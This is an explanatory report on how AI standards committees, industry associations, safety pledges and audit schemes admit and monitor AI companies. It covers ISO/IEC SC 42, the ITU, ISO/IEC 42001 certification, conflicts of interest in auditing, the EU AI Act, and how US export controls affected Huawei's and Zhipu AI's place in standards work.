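# How international AI standards bodies and safety initiatives admit and monitor companies

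## How companies join and how they are checked

AI companies help to write many of the rules that apply to their own products. Their engineers sit on the committees that draft technical standards, their executives sign safety pledges at international summits, and some of them have set up associations to agree on good practice among themselves. Little of this is compulsory. A company usually decides for itself whether to apply or sign, and the body on the other side (a standards organisation, a group of competitors, a government) decides whether to let it in and what to ask of it afterwards. Five questions bring out how these bodies differ:

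1. Who may join? Some bodies take any company that applies and some only the developers of the most capable models. Others admit countries alone, so that a company's staff have to come in through a national delegation.
2. What evidence does anyone examine before admission? This examination, or screening, can involve a file of documents on the company's safety work, or nothing beyond a signature.
3. What power does the company then have? It may gain a vote, a hand in the drafting or a seat on the board. A company that signs a pledge may gain only duties.
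4. Who checks its conduct afterwards? Monitoring can fall to the body itself, to a regulator, to an auditor or to the company.
5. What follows a breach? The possibilities run from a fine or expulsion to bad publicity, and in some cases nothing happens at all.

A body's admission rules and its monitoring can differ in strictness. It can screen companies carefully when they apply and never check them again, or it can let any company sign and audit every member each year.

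### Four kinds of arrangement

Standards committees write technical documents that companies anywhere may choose to follow. The main committee for AI is run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Company experts take part through national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN or Britain's BSI.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association of AI developers, a private body whose members set the terms of entry. According to its *Membership* page, it asks applicants to show that they can build or deploy frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached) and that they have a record of safety work.

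A pledge is a public promise that a company makes to one or more governments without the backing of a statute. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), 16 companies made pledges at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which are documents on how they will assess and limit severe risks, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within bounds.

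Companies are free not to sign codes backed by law, just as they are with pledges. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs and complies gains a recognised way to show that it meets the EU's AI Act. A developer that declines to sign the code must still satisfy the Act by some other route, whereas one that does not sign the Seoul pledge has no obligations under it.

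Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and let governments with different legal systems agree on one text. The paper also lists the ways such measures fail: companies can, without penalty, decline to take part, sign and do nothing, keep only some of their promises, or act in ways that outsiders cannot verify. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul pledge in the UK government announcement but said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

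### How a voluntary text gains force

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on product rules, defines a standard as a document from a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory". If compliance is mandatory, the document is a technical regulation, so an authority can turn a standard into a regulation by requiring compliance, without changing the wording.

Legislators and regulators can make a voluntary standard binding by referring to it in a regulation or by copying out its contents, according to ISO's paper on *private standards*. US federal and state agencies have converted tens of thousands of provisions from voluntary codes and standards into binding rules by reference, according to the Penn Program on Regulation's *VCS Handout* (2022). Standards also have a role in private law. Two businesses can write a standard into a contract to define what the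 supplier must deliver, and a court in a product liability case can use one to decide how careful the manufacturer should have been. IACET (2026), an accreditation body for training providers, adds that standards can also take effect through procurement rules and through the market, where buyers can make a standard a condition of sale even if no law mentions it. The EU also has harmonised standards, which a company can follow to count as meeting a law.

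International standards influence national law in a way that domestic standards do not. Under the WTO agreement, a government that needs a technical regulation must normally base it on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. A safety regulation that follows an international standard is also presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Governments therefore have a legal reason to adopt a committee's text instead of writing their own. It is debatable how far this applies to AI, because the agreement covers products but not services, and many customers use AI models only over the internet. Still, by any of the routes above, a voluntary standard that a company helps to draft may become a legal duty, though nobody drafting it can be sure of that at the time.

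### Conflicts of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as circumstances in which a secondary interest, such as money, might unduly influence a judgement that ought to serve a primary interest, such as patients' welfare. For AI rules, the primary interest is public safety, and a conflict arises when someone who writes or applies a rule gains or loses from its content.

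On this definition, a conflict exists whether or not anybody gives way to it. The National Academies committee thinks people miss the point when they protest, as they often do, that money would never sway them. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and those competent to judge the decision itself may only manage it after the damage. The severity of a conflict can be judged in advance, and the committee does so by looking at the size of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, the person's freedom in deciding, how many people a bad decision would affect, and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Rules for frontier AI do badly by most of these measures. The sums are large, and discretion is wide, since Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for auditing such systems.

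The most visible of the conflict's three forms is a company writing the rule that binds it. Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Seoul pledge is a less obvious case, because each company sets the risk thresholds it promises not to cross, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe the effect of safeguards vaguely, which leaves outside checkers few specific claims to confirm or refute.

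A company can also pay its own auditor, an arrangement that has been tested experimentally in a different industry. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, where polluting plants had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose the right to practise for filing inaccurate reports. Even so, in 29% of audits under the ordinary system, the auditor reported a reading as within the legal limit when an independent measurement was above it. Some audits sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that auditors did not always take them.

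For half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had a technical agency repeat a random fifth of the measurements unannounced. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some auditors worked under the old and new terms at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

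The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to other sectors. AI calls for particular caution because evaluators have not settled what to measure and need the developer's cooperation to measure much of it, whereas a second team can measure the same chimney a fortnight later. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator who publishes an unwelcome finding may not get access to the developer's next model. This applies just as much to a charity that takes no money from the company.

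In the remaining form, the company supplies the only evidence about itself. Wang and colleagues scored companies on pledges they had made to the White House in 2023. They found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor the pledges, and they worked solely from what the companies had published. A low score could therefore mean that a company had done little or that it had disclosed little. They defend the method as fair because companies "control their scores by deciding what information to publish". The defence is reasonable, but that control is also the problem with relying on companies' own evidence.

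### Remedies and their limits

Disclosure is the easiest remedy to apply. If an expert declares her shares in a developer, readers can discount her opinion, but she still owns the shares. The National Academies committee regards disclosure as usually necessary but not sufficient. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. A first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, already requires evaluators to declare financial dependence, though here too the members wrote the rule for themselves. Disclosure helps least where the company is the only source of evidence, because disclosing more only adds to the company's own account of itself. Wang and colleagues therefore ask for disclosures that the public can verify.

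Recusal goes further by removing anyone with a stake from the decision. It works when someone else is competent to decide, which is doubtful in frontier AI because many of the experts hold equity in the companies. Brundage and colleagues fear that a complete ban on auditors with a stake would leave too few qualified people. They suggest barring the lead auditor from holding a direct stake in the company under audit, but letting recent employees do narrow technical work under that lead. They concede that the auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, so they propose that leads sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. Recusal is even less useful on a standards committee, because every developer on it has a stake in the text and much of the expertise would be lost if they all withdrew.

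Committees tend to balance their membership by giving seats to academics, consumer groups or regulators as well as industry. There is a precedent in medicine, where US federal rules require the boards that approve research on human subjects to include at least one member from outside the institution. A weaker version lets outsiders comment without giving them a seat. For example, standards bodies that accept the WTO agreement's code of good practice must normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft and take them into account. Balanced membership can stop one interest from outvoting the rest, but it doesn't give a consumer group access to a developer's private test results or the staff to take part in years of drafting.

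Independent funding would directly address the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors, and the Gujarat results are the best argument for it. The money for AI audits could come from insurers, a pool administered by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues set out these options but do not choose between them because they consider the evidence thin. A milder measure is to cap the share of an auditor's annual fees that can come from one client, which other fields often set at 10% or 15%. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist audit firm might exceed that cap with every client. None of these arrangements removes the developer's control over access. That would take a legal right of entry or a standard contract that companies could not renegotiate each time. Many of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate,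 certify or insure AI systems and stand to gain from more auditing, so its case for audits should be treated with the same caution as any other interested opinion.

The companies with the most to gain from weak rules also hold most of the technical knowledge needed to write good ones, and no remedy removes this conflict. Some of that knowledge is expertise, which is scarce outside the companies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Apollo Research, one of the better-known evaluators, had between 15 and 20 staff. Governments can fix this shortage over time by funding salaries. The rest of the knowledge consists of facts about particular models, such as how a company trained a model, how it uses the model internally and which safeguards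 failed in testing. Outsiders learn these facts only if the company shares them or a law compels it to. A body that excludes developers therefore has to write rules without this information, while one that admits them relies on an interested party for it and can hardly threaten to expel that party.

A company's interests may also lead it to support stricter rules or checks. A developer may favour a strict requirement that its rivals cannot meet, or want a credible audit because customers would trust its products more. Both motives are still secondary interests in the medical sense, and they make the direction of the bias harder to guess.

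Medicine sometimes allows people with a conflict of interest to take part. The National Academies committee would let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early clinical trial of it, as an exception and under safeguards, if the trial might be less safe without that scientist. The equivalent for AI would be to take information and even draft text from developers but leave the decision to people with no stake in it. That would work only if those people had enough of the same scarce expertise to tell a sound technical objection from a self-serving one.

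## ISO, IEC and ITU: companies enter through national bodies and governments

The joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), was created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country, so a developer that wants a say in its standards has to work through one of them. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the committee's secretariat and Wael Diab as its chair until the end of 2027. By July 2026 SC 42 had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

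### How an employee comes to draft a standard

ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the procedure in the Directives, a rulebook reissued this year as a single text for both organisations. An employee of an AI company starts at the national standards body, usually by joining its mirror committee, the group that follows SC 42's work and decides the country's position on it. Luxembourg's mirror committee for AI has 28 delegates. Under the Directives, each country sets its own terms of entry and national bodies need only take account of all relevant interests at home, so practice varies. DIN in Germany charges organisations for a committee seat, while some other bodies charge nothing. National bodies generally expect an applicant to come from an organisation established in the country and to know something about the subject. A multinational can be established in several countries, and some companies have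 experts in several national delegations.

A new standard begins as a proposal, which a company cannot submit itself. Its national body can, and so can some of the outside organisations formally linked to the committee. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve the proposal, and in a committee with 17 or more participating countries, at least five of those in favour must promise to provide experts. A vote against does not count unless the country gives a reason. The proposer also nominates a project leader and should try to supply a first draft. If a national body takes up a company's idea, the project may begin with the company's own text and one of its employees in charge.

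Working groups do the drafting, and every project must now belong to one, which is the first change listed in ISO's *Key changes and what they mean to you* (2026). National bodies appoint the group's experts individually, and only registered experts may take part, although the convenor (the group's chair) can invite a guest to up to two meetings. The committee can cap the number of experts from each country. ISO or IEC removes inactive experts if their national body gives no satisfactory answer, and the same country cannot reappoint them to that group for a year. The group works by consensus, which under the Directives means resolving substantial objections.

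When the group has a draft, the national bodies in the committee get at least eight weeks to comment. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, then vote on a later draft and usually on a final draft too. Each country has one vote. Approval has long required the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The company's employee has no vote at this stage but may sit on the mirror committee that decides the country's vote, and can argue there for a text he or she helped write.

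None of these steps requires anyone to examine the employer's safety record. A developer that released a model without testing it can put forward an expert on the same terms as one that delayed a release to fix a fault. This makes sense for screw-thread standards, because a manufacturer's past conduct has little bearing on whether its engineer understands screws. In AI safety, however, the expert may be drafting a procedure that her employer failed to follow.

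The Directives treat divided loyalty mainly as a matter of nationality. Committee chairs, convenors and project leaders must act internationally and give up any national position while they serve. The clauses that define these posts do not similarly require them to set aside their employers' positions. Ordinary experts appointed by a country "act in a personal capacity", so a developer's engineer does not formally speak for the developer or the country. She still has a salary and shares from the developer, so the conflict of interest remains, and the rule may make it harder for colleagues to tell whose view they are hearing.

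In practice, companies and others are kept out mostly by the cost of staff time. Projects can take three years to reach the approval stage, and the rules cancel any that take longer unless they get an extension of up to a year. A large developer can pay an engineer to attend throughout. In reply to an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that the organisations it funds to represent consumers, workers and other interests still struggle to contribute to international standards. It attributed this largely to the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

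### Liaison organisations and misconduct

An organisation can also take part in SC 42 through liaison status, which does not depend on a national delegation. Liaison organisations must be non-profit, so companies cannot hold this status themselves, but their trade associations and consortia can if they are multinational and competent in the field and have a process for consulting their stakeholders. ISO or IEC checks these conditions and consults the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must then approve the application.

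The status has three categories. Organisations in category A can attend committee meetings, propose new standards and appoint experts, who may lead projects. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations, which can follow the work. Organisations in category C join a single working group and cannot lead it. None of these organisations can vote, but the committee must treat their comments the same way as comments from countries.

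SC 42 has 26 liaison organisations in category A and three in category C, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the OECD. None of them is an AI developer, but two, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, have developers as members, so a company with an expert in a national delegation may have a second way to be heard. The TIC Council, a trade association in category C, represents testing, inspection and certification companies that sell audits, including some for which SC 42 writes the requirements.

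All participants must follow the ISO and IEC codes of conduct. Those in ISO work are also subject to a declaration that covers, among other things, copyright in their contributions. The codes cover how people behave in standards work, so a company does not breach them by releasing an unsafe product. ISO (2023), a paper for ISO's technical management board, sets out what can happen to someone who breaks the code. The person may have to take training, step down until the training is complete, or hand the role to someone else. The most severe measure is to withdraw support for the person's further participation, in that committee or in others. All of these measures apply to individuals, and none of them stops a national body from appointing a colleague from the same company.

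### The ITU lets companies join, with their government's approval

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. It also writes standards, called Recommendations, some of which concern AI. Its full members are states, but companies can join one of its three sectors, such as the one for standardisation, as Sector Members. They pay an annual contribution of tens of thousands of Swiss francs. A company that wants to follow only one study group, the ITU's equivalent of a technical committee, can become an Associate for less.

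Under the ITU's Convention, a treaty, a company needs the approval of the state concerned to join. Some governments examine each application, while others have authorised the ITU's Secretary-General to accept companies directly. A government can also end the membership of a company it approved, which takes effect after six months. ISO's rules give governments no such power over individual experts, although a government may have influence where the national standards body is a public agency. Neither organisation has criteria for admission based on how safely a company develops AI. A government could refuse a developer over safety at the ITU, but it could also refuse for commercial or diplomatic reasons.

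Sector Members have a more direct role than companies have at ISO. They can submit proposals in their own name, supply chairs for study groups and help to adopt Recommendations. The standardisation sector has a fast procedure for purely technical texts, in which governments and companies have four weeks to comment and the text passes if nobody raises a substantive point. A company that opposes a technical text can therefore slow it down on its own, whereas in SC 42 its employee has to persuade the working group or a national body. Recommendations that affect policy or regulation follow a slower route, in which governments decide. Only states have a formal vote.

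### The WTO principles

ISO and IEC have a reason to keep membership open. International standards have a special status in trade law, and a WTO committee has adopted six principles for deciding which standards count as international. The Directives list them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Openness means that membership should be available without discrimination to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. This principle protects countries and gives companies no right to a seat. A national body that turned away a developer would not obviously breach it, but a rule excluding a whole country's delegation would be hard to defend. Companies under sanctions raise separate questions of export law.

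Impartiality has more to do with companies, because the process should not favour particular suppliers, countries or regions. SC 42 formally meets this principle by giving each country one vote and requiring consensus in drafting. These rules are weaker against a supplier with more people in the room, because they do not equalise the number of staff that companies can afford to send.

If SC 42 required companies to show that they had assessed severe risks from their models before taking part, the largest developers would find the paperwork easiest, and smaller rivals might fairly complain of favouritism. The committee would also need someone to judge the evidence, and it has no inspectors. Requiring participants to declare their employers and financial interests would fit the principles better, and the principle of transparency would support it.

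### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 does not monitor the companies that take part in it, but any organisation can pay for a kind of monitoring, an audit against one of the committee's standards, ISO/IEC 42001. The standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs the AI it develops or uses. ISO does not issue certificates itself, so a company hires a certification body, whose auditors decide whether the system meets the standard.

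The company first defines the scope, which may cover the whole organisation or only certain products. It must assess its AI risks and the effects of its systems on people and society, then choose controls to deal with them. The standard lists controls, and the company must explain which it applies and why it leaves out the rest. Auditors first read the documents to see whether the company is ready. On a second visit, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the procedures. If the company passes, its certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit at least once a year and a full reassessment before renewal.

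A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, can assess a certification body's competence and independence and accredit it for a particular standard. The general rules for certifying management systems bar a certifier from auditing a system on which it recently advised the client. ISO/IEC 42006, which SC 42 published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, notably on what auditors must know and how much time an audit should take. By then, certifiers had already issued certificates under the general rules. Accreditation is often voluntary, so a buyer who wants to rely on a certificate should check whether the certifier has it.

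The audited company chooses and pays its certifier, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the ordinary system. A lenient audit is probably harder to detect in AI certification than it was in Gujarat, because a management audit produces a judgement about procedures and seldom a single number. ISO/IEC 42006 can make auditors more competent, but the audited company still hires them.

If auditors find a serious failure, the company must correct it within a set time. The certifier can suspend the certificate if the system persistently fails the requirements or the company refuses a surveillance audit. If the company does not resolve the suspension in time, usually within six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The company must then stop advertising the certificate and may lose customers that require certification. It pays no fine and can apply to another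 certifier. It can also keep its experts on SC 42, since the rules for appointing them do not require certification.

A certificate of this kind is evidence of how a company manages its models rather than how the models behave. Suppose a developer's procedure requires it to check, before release, whether each new model can help with cyberattacks. The auditor can confirm that the procedure exists, that someone is responsible for it and that the records show staff carried it out. In a model test, evaluators would give the model hacking tasks and measure how many it completed. The developer could pass the audit with a weak set of tasks, so the model could be dangerous even though everyone followed the procedure. But an audit can reveal problems that a model test misses, such as staff who ignore warnings or a manager who can override a failed check without giving a reason. The certificate also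 stays valid between surveillance audits, even if a frontier developer releases several models in that time.

SC 42 is working on standards that apply more directly to AI products, including a series on testing AI and guidance for designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. Until such schemes exist and someone requires their use, a 42001 certificate will provide little information about any particular model.

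### Why the European Commission rejected 42001 for the AI Act

Some advisers expected the standard to become a way to comply with EU law. In January 2024 the law firm DLA Piper (2024) wrote that CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, were expected to adopt 42001, which would make it a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

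Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, to run a quality management system. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that it had assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against this article and found the standard unsuitable because it is based on a different understanding of risk and has a different overall objective.

The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) contrasts the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, with definitions that treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, where a deviation can be good or bad. Under the latter, a company selling recruitment software might list a missed launch date, a lost customer and unfair rejections in the same register and weigh them against its business aims,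 whereas the Act requires it to start from the harm to applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 narrows the gap by requiring companies to consider effects on individuals and society, but it gives them much more freedom than the Act does to decide which risks to accept.

The objectives differ in a similar way. A 42001 system helps an organisation govern its AI in line with its own policies and obligations, while the Act's system is meant to ensure that each high-risk product complies with the law. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to be tested before they go on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has already set. In slides assessing 42001 together with ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, the Commission criticises both for concentrating on the organisation and covering too little about the product. It also finds gaps in technical coverage and too much guidance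 with too few requirements. The last criticism fits 23894 better, because 42001 contains requirements that auditors can certify against.

The finding applies only to Article 17, and 42001 is still useful to a company that has adopted it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the standard helps to set up an AI management system, but that the mismatch led the Commission to request a new standard. The result is EN 18286, which Portail Qualité listed as published in July 2026. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* points out that in the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, "quality" means compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act. An annex to the draft matches its clauses to those of 42001, so a company certified to 42001 can reuse part of its work. The company still has to fill the gaps, and its certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with Article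 17.

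## Export controls: which companies may take part in standards work

Even if ISO or IEEE admits a company's engineers, a government can restrict what other participants may tell them. The United States does this through the Entity List, which names organisations that controlled goods, software and technology can't be exported to without a licence. To add an organisation, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, according to *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The list was meant to control trade, but it began to affect standards work in May 2019, when the department added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

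### Huawei and the standards bodies in 2019

The listing took effect on 16 May 2019 and covered Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States. Another 46 affiliates followed in August. Several technical bodies restricted the company within days, though many of the restrictions were narrower than they appeared from the headlines.

The best-known case is IEEE, an engineers' association incorporated in New York. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association, writes the standard behind Wi-Fi and never barred Huawei. On 19 May, it announced that companies on the export-control list could still attend public sessions, present proposals, remain members and vote. They could also attend leadership meetings, but not join technical discussions there. A revised statement of 23 May kept these terms.

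IEEE as a whole was stricter about its journals. A statement it issued on 22 May barred listed companies from seeing other people's papers until IEEE had accepted them, so Huawei's staff could no longer peer review submissions. The statement also barred them from nonpublic technical meetings. The peer-review ban became public when a screenshot of an email to journal editors spread on Chinese social media, and IEEE confirmed it on 29 May, according to Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts*. The next day, the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*.

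On 2 June, 11 days after the first statement, IEEE (2019) issued a replacement that let Huawei's employees review and edit papers again. The South China Morning Post reported that the US government had clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publications. Huawei's employees still could not take part in closed technical discussions.

The industry consortia also took different approaches. The Wi-Fi Alliance (2019), which certifies Wi-Fi products, said on 29 May that it had temporarily restricted Huawei's participation in activities covered by the US order but had not revoked its membership. The SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, had put Huawei back on its membership list by then. A Huawei representative quoted in Android Authority's *HUAWEI was reinstated in the SD Association (Updated)* (2019) said the association had temporarily modified the membership but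 never cancelled it. MobileSyrup reported that Huawei itself gave notice on 17 May that it was withdrawing from JEDEC, which writes standards for microelectronics. Android Authority (2019) reported that Huawei later rejoined.

The Star's *Huawei's membership with SD, WiFi and Bluetooth alliances restored* (2019) reported that the company was back in three consortia by 30 May. Being listed as a member doesn't show that Huawei's engineers had returned to every technical meeting, and the Wi-Fi Alliance gave no date for the end of its restriction.

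### Why a conversation can need a licence

US export rules cover technology as well as goods, including technology shared in writing or speech. If an engineer from an American company explains a controlled production method to a Huawei engineer during a meeting, she has released technology to Huawei and may need a licence, whether they meet in California or Geneva. IEEE warned its volunteers that an email could also count as a release, and that violations could lead to fines or prison. Applying for a licence was seldom practical, because the Bureau's policy was to presume that it would refuse licences for Huawei.

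The export rules do not cover published information, including what people say at meetings open to the interested public. This is why Huawei could stay in IEEE's public standards sessions but not in its closed technical ones. IEEE (2019) told members that a meeting counts as open if interested and technically qualified people can attend, any fee reasonably reflects the cost, and attendees may take notes.

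IEEE also had to decide whether the restrictions on Huawei applied to employees of its subsidiaries. An employee of an unlisted subsidiary could take part without restriction as an individual. But in groups where companies are the members, the same employee was subject to any restrictions on the parent, because the parent could take over the subsidiary's membership and direct its vote.

The government changed its guidance repeatedly. On 22 May 2019, the Bureau issued a temporary licence that allowed, among other things, the work with Huawei needed to develop 5G standards in recognised bodies. It removed that provision in August, saying existing rules were sufficient, and posted an advisory opinion on standards work instead. In June 2020, it withdrew the opinion and issued the first of three rules.

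### The rules of 2020, 2022 and 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) covered only Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. It let companies share some lightly controlled technology with them without a licence to develop or revise a standard, if the work took place in a "standards organization" as defined in a federal circular. The technology had to be either EAR99, meaning that the export regulations cover it but the Commerce Control List does not name it, or controlled on that list only for anti-terrorism reasons.

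The rule did not extend this permission to any other listed company. An American engineer could now talk to Huawei but might not know which other participants worked for listed companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) told the Bureau that the restrictions had particularly affected its members' standards work. Most of the 22 relevant comments on the rule warned that the uncertainty remained.

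In 2022 the Bureau based the exemption on the activity rather than the kind of organisation hosting it. Companies could release technology while developing, adopting or applying a standard, as long as they intended to publish the result. The new rule added software under the same light controls, as well as some cryptographic software and technology, and extended the exemption, previously limited to Huawei, to the rest of the Entity List. It lifted only the licence requirement that came from being listed under the main provision, so separate restrictions, such as those on military end users, still applied. More than 400 entities were added to the list under other provisions between the 2020 and 2024 rules. The Bureau also asked whether the exemption was wide enough for fields such as AI.

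The current approach dates from July 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took qualifying exchanges outside the export regulations altogether. An exchange qualifies if it meets two conditions:

1. The technology or software falls into one of the lightly controlled classes or the specified cryptographic group, as in 2022.
2. The work concerns a published standard, or one that the participants intend to publish.

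The exemption now applies to everyone restricted by that part of the regulations, including military end users. Standards-related activity covers writing, revising, interpreting and implementing a standard, as well as checking whether something meets it (conformity assessment). The Bureau deleted a phrase that had limited the exemption to standards "with which compliance is not mandatory". Commenters had said that whether a standard was voluntary or mandatory made no difference to the people developing it. The deletion avoids doubt about whether the exemption covers AI standards written to support legislation, such as those for the EU's AI Act.

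ANSI (2024), SC 42's secretariat, described the rule as an effort to remove unnecessary barriers to participation. For SC 42, the rule appears to solve most of the problem. ISO's working groups meet in private, but they intend to publish their work. ISO charges for many standards, but the Bureau still considers a standard published if any interested person can pay the fee. An American engineer can therefore discuss how to test an AI system with an engineer from a listed company if the technology she reveals is lightly controlled, but she cannot explain a chipmaking process subject to stricter controls.

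The exemption is less useful for safety work that does not lead to a standard. If two developers wanted to warn each other privately about a flaw in their safeguards, and the warning contained controlled technology, the exemption would not cover them without a published standard or a plan to produce one. A commenter on the 2022 rule said its organisation was missing time-sensitive information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities because sharing it fell outside the definition. Others asked the Bureau to cover general exchanges about emerging issues, but the 2024 definition still requires a link to a standard.

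### Zhipu AI

Six months after the 2024 rule, the Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, to its Entity List. The company had signed the Seoul safety pledge in May 2024. Its investors have included Alibaba and Tencent, according to the Malay Mail (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) announced the decision on 15 January 2025, and it took effect the next day. The department said the ten Zhipu entities it listed had advanced China's military modernisation through advanced AI research, but its stated reason did not identify a military customer or project.

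Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision, according to Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control* (2025). The company also claimed to develop AI to the highest safety standards, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. The US listed Zhipu on a charge concerning military research, not for failing to publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul.

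The listing appears to have lasted until at least April 2026, when Digital Policy Alert (2025), a database of technology rules, still showed it as in force. The committee of officials that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025).

It is less clear whether the listing changed what Zhipu does in standards bodies or under the Seoul pledge. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that Zhipu would suffer abroad, but there is no public evidence that a standards body has restricted the company or that it has lost its place among the Seoul signatories. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, since companies can be left out of informal discussions without any announcement. Still, the law gives little reason to expect a repeat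 of 2019. China's national standards body can nominate Zhipu's engineers to ISO, and the 2024 exemption lets American experts work with them on a draft. The Entity List also does not prevent a company from making a public promise about safety.

### The arguments over exclusion

Supporters of exclusion argue that a company working for a hostile military could use technical meetings to learn what its rivals know and to steer a standard towards its own products. Android Authority noted, for example, that rejoining the Wi-Fi Alliance would give Huawei early access to new Wi-Fi technologies and influence over them. Another objection is that a company listed for its role in surveillance could help to write a standard on facial recognition and weaken safeguards against such use. In October 2019, the Commerce Department listed SenseTime, Megvii and other Chinese companies over the repression of Muslim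 minorities in Xinjiang.

The evidence for keeping listed companies out of standards meetings is stronger on their alleged ties than on the benefits of excluding them. In both 2022 and 2024, the Bureau concluded that the United States would lose more security by giving up influence over standards than by releasing low-level technology to listed companies. Its judgement carries weight because it administers the list, although it also considers commercial interests, citing the market share of American companies in its rules. The Bureau did not extend the argument to advanced technology, which remains controlled even for discussion in standards meetings.

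Opponents say that exclusion splits standards, because companies left out of one body can develop their own standards elsewhere. Much of the reported damage from the controls was to American participation. According to the Bureau's 2024 account, American companies stopped sharing information in some international bodies because listed companies were taking part, and standards bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it away from any meeting that a listed company might attend. Huawei, which the controls had targeted, was still active in many international standards organisations in 2020.

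Most of this evidence comes from businesses and standards organisations that wanted looser rules. The Bureau accepted their account without saying how many meetings were missed or naming a rival standard that resulted. The IEEE episode supports part of their account. A US body imposed a restriction and withdrew it after the government clarified the law, and in the meantime a Chinese association threatened to end some cooperation. But that dispute concerned journals and didn't produce a separate Chinese standard.

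Exclusion may also keep out the companies it is most important for safety rules to cover. One commenter warned that listed companies, many of them large, might keep security flaws to themselves if standards bodies shut them out. An AI developer could likewise withhold what it learns about dangerous behaviour in its models while still offering them to users abroad. If the developer takes part, other experts have a chance to obtain that information, but the developer does not have to provide it. Zhipu, for example, had joined the Seoul pledge but did not publish its safety framework on time.

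## The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act

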